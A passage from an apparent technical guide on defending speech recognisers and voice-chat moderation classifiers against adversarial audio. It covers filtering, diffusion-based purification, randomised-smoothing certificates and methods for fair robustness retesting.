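The paper's headline result, that attacks became 24.33 decibels louder, compares the first row with the row for Φ = 12, where only two attacks succeeded. The 13.4-decibel increase at Φ = 6 is more reliable because it is based on 46 successful attacks. Stronger filtering also removes useful speech. On unaltered recordings, the word error rate was 5.9% for ordinary Kaldi, 6.1% at Φ = 0 and 7.8% at Φ = 14.

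In the listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of six versions of each clip: the original, the deliberately bad anchor, an attack on ordinary Kaldi, and attacks on three filtered systems. The ratings differed strongly between versions, and the team concludes that people can clearly hear the attacks on the filtered systems. That is very plausible when the added noise has more power than the speech. But the main statistical test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares all six versions together, and the original and the anchor would be rated differently anyway.

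This repair is less useful for voice chat, where an attack can work even if people notice it. But the team's filter also gives testers an easy check. When the team filtered the recordings before giving them to ordinary Kaldi, its word error rate rose from 5.9% to 8.7%, so it had been relying on sound that people can't hear. Testers can run any classifier's seed clips through the same filter and count how many classifications change.

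### Cleaning the input

Cleaning the audio before classification requires no change to the classifier. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduces AudioPure, which adds a little random noise to mask the perturbation. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step, then reconstructs the speech for the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues compared several cleaning methods on a recent speech recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR. The table gives the recogniser's word error rates on speech with random noise and on speech altered by T-SemAttack. Resampling and Mel inversion are two of the alterations that WaveGuard uses for detection.

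| Cleaning | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| DeepFilterNet3, a noise-removal network | 1.1% | 37.8% |
| Resampling | 5.3% | 55.8% |
| Mel inversion | 6.6% | 59.0% |
| AudioPure | 8.7% | 21.6% |

AudioPure removed most of the attack's effect but more than doubled the errors on ordinary noisy speech. Cleaning every recording would therefore add errors even when there was no attack. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes varying the strength of the cleaning according to how the detector responds to each recording.

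These attacks were not designed to get past the cleaning. Chen and colleagues tried 22 ways of altering the input to a speaker recogniser, including smoothing, filtering and compression, and most stopped working against attacks that were designed to get past them. Cleaning also can't undo most of the changes users make to evade a classifier. For example, a noise remover isn't designed to change a clearly spoken "sheet" back into a swear word.

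### What a certificate covers

Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee. The operator makes many copies of a recording, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and uses the most common label. If a share *p* of noisy copies gets that label, and *p* is more than half, no added sound smaller than

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. This is the earlier formula for the distance to a flat boundary, with *p* in place of 1 − μ, and σ is again the standard deviation of the noise. For the majority vote, however, *R* is a proven minimum whatever the shape of the underlying classifier's boundary.

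In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified the correct label for about 92% of spoken keywords and 66% to 69% of environmental sounds. But the guarantees cover only extremely quiet changes. For keywords, the median certificate covered changes no louder than 84 decibels below the recording when the team used the faintest noise it tried, and 66 decibels below when it used the loudest. A change 66 decibels below the recording has about a four-millionth of its power.

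Louder noise would certify larger changes as long as the classifier could still label the noisy copies correctly. The median certificates are all 3.2σ, the most that the team could establish with 10,000 copies at their chosen confidence level. For a one-second clip, a change of that size is about 32 decibels quieter than the noise itself. To certify changes at an SNR of 30 decibels in this way, the classifier would have to label all 10,000 copies correctly with noise slightly louder than the speech.

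The certificate also applies only to the form of the audio that received the noise. Park and colleagues point out that a guarantee for a spectrogram doesn't translate directly into one for the recording. Ring modulation and changes of pitch alter the samples far more than any of these certificates cover. Transcripts are harder to certify than labels because they can change in many small ways. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) avoids this problem by checking only whether the word error rate stays below a chosen limit.

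### A fair retest

The tester should run the old and new models on the same altered clips, with thresholds that give both the same false alarm rate on harmless speech. The models may classify different unaltered clips correctly, so the comparison should use only clips that both get right before alteration, with ordinary accuracy reported separately. The tester should also count the failures that retraining fixed separately from those it introduced, since a net gain can hide new failures.

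Some kinds of change must stay out of the training data. Developers could train on everything except echo and reverberation, test on those two, and then repeat with another group left out. Similar effects belong in the same group, because training on echoes probably helps with reverberation. All versions of a sentence, and all recordings of a speaker, should also be kept together in either the training data or the test data. Developers who use held-out changes to choose between versions of the model need a different set of changes for the final test, because they will have picked the version that happened to do best on the first set.

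The tester has to compute new adversarial examples on the retrained model, because old ones show only whether those particular recordings still fool the classifier. The search should include any filtering or cleaning and, if the defence is random, average over many random draws. Chen and colleagues combined adversarial training with a step that randomly compresses the sound's features, and measured 85.5% accuracy under a 100-step attack. After they averaged over more draws and tuned the step size, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 clips was 60.6%. The defence still beat adversarial training alone, which scored 47.0% under a similarly tuned attack, but the first test had made it look much stronger than it was. The tester should also include a different kind of attack, such as Kenansville.

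User clips also need to be new, because players may change their tricks after the update. The tester should have people listen to random samples of live audio in the first few weeks and again some months later.

The harmless clips should include unaltered speech and speech with every change used in training. If nearly all the training clips with a voice changer are abusive, the model may learn to flag the voice changer. Testers should also measure false alarms on harmless speech separately for each accent. Wang and colleagues put Indian and Singaporean accents in the same group as sound-alike words. False alarms in that group rose from one to four, but the figures don't show whether the rise affected people with those accents. Measuring a false alarm rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 harmless clips for each accent, preferably from many different speakers.
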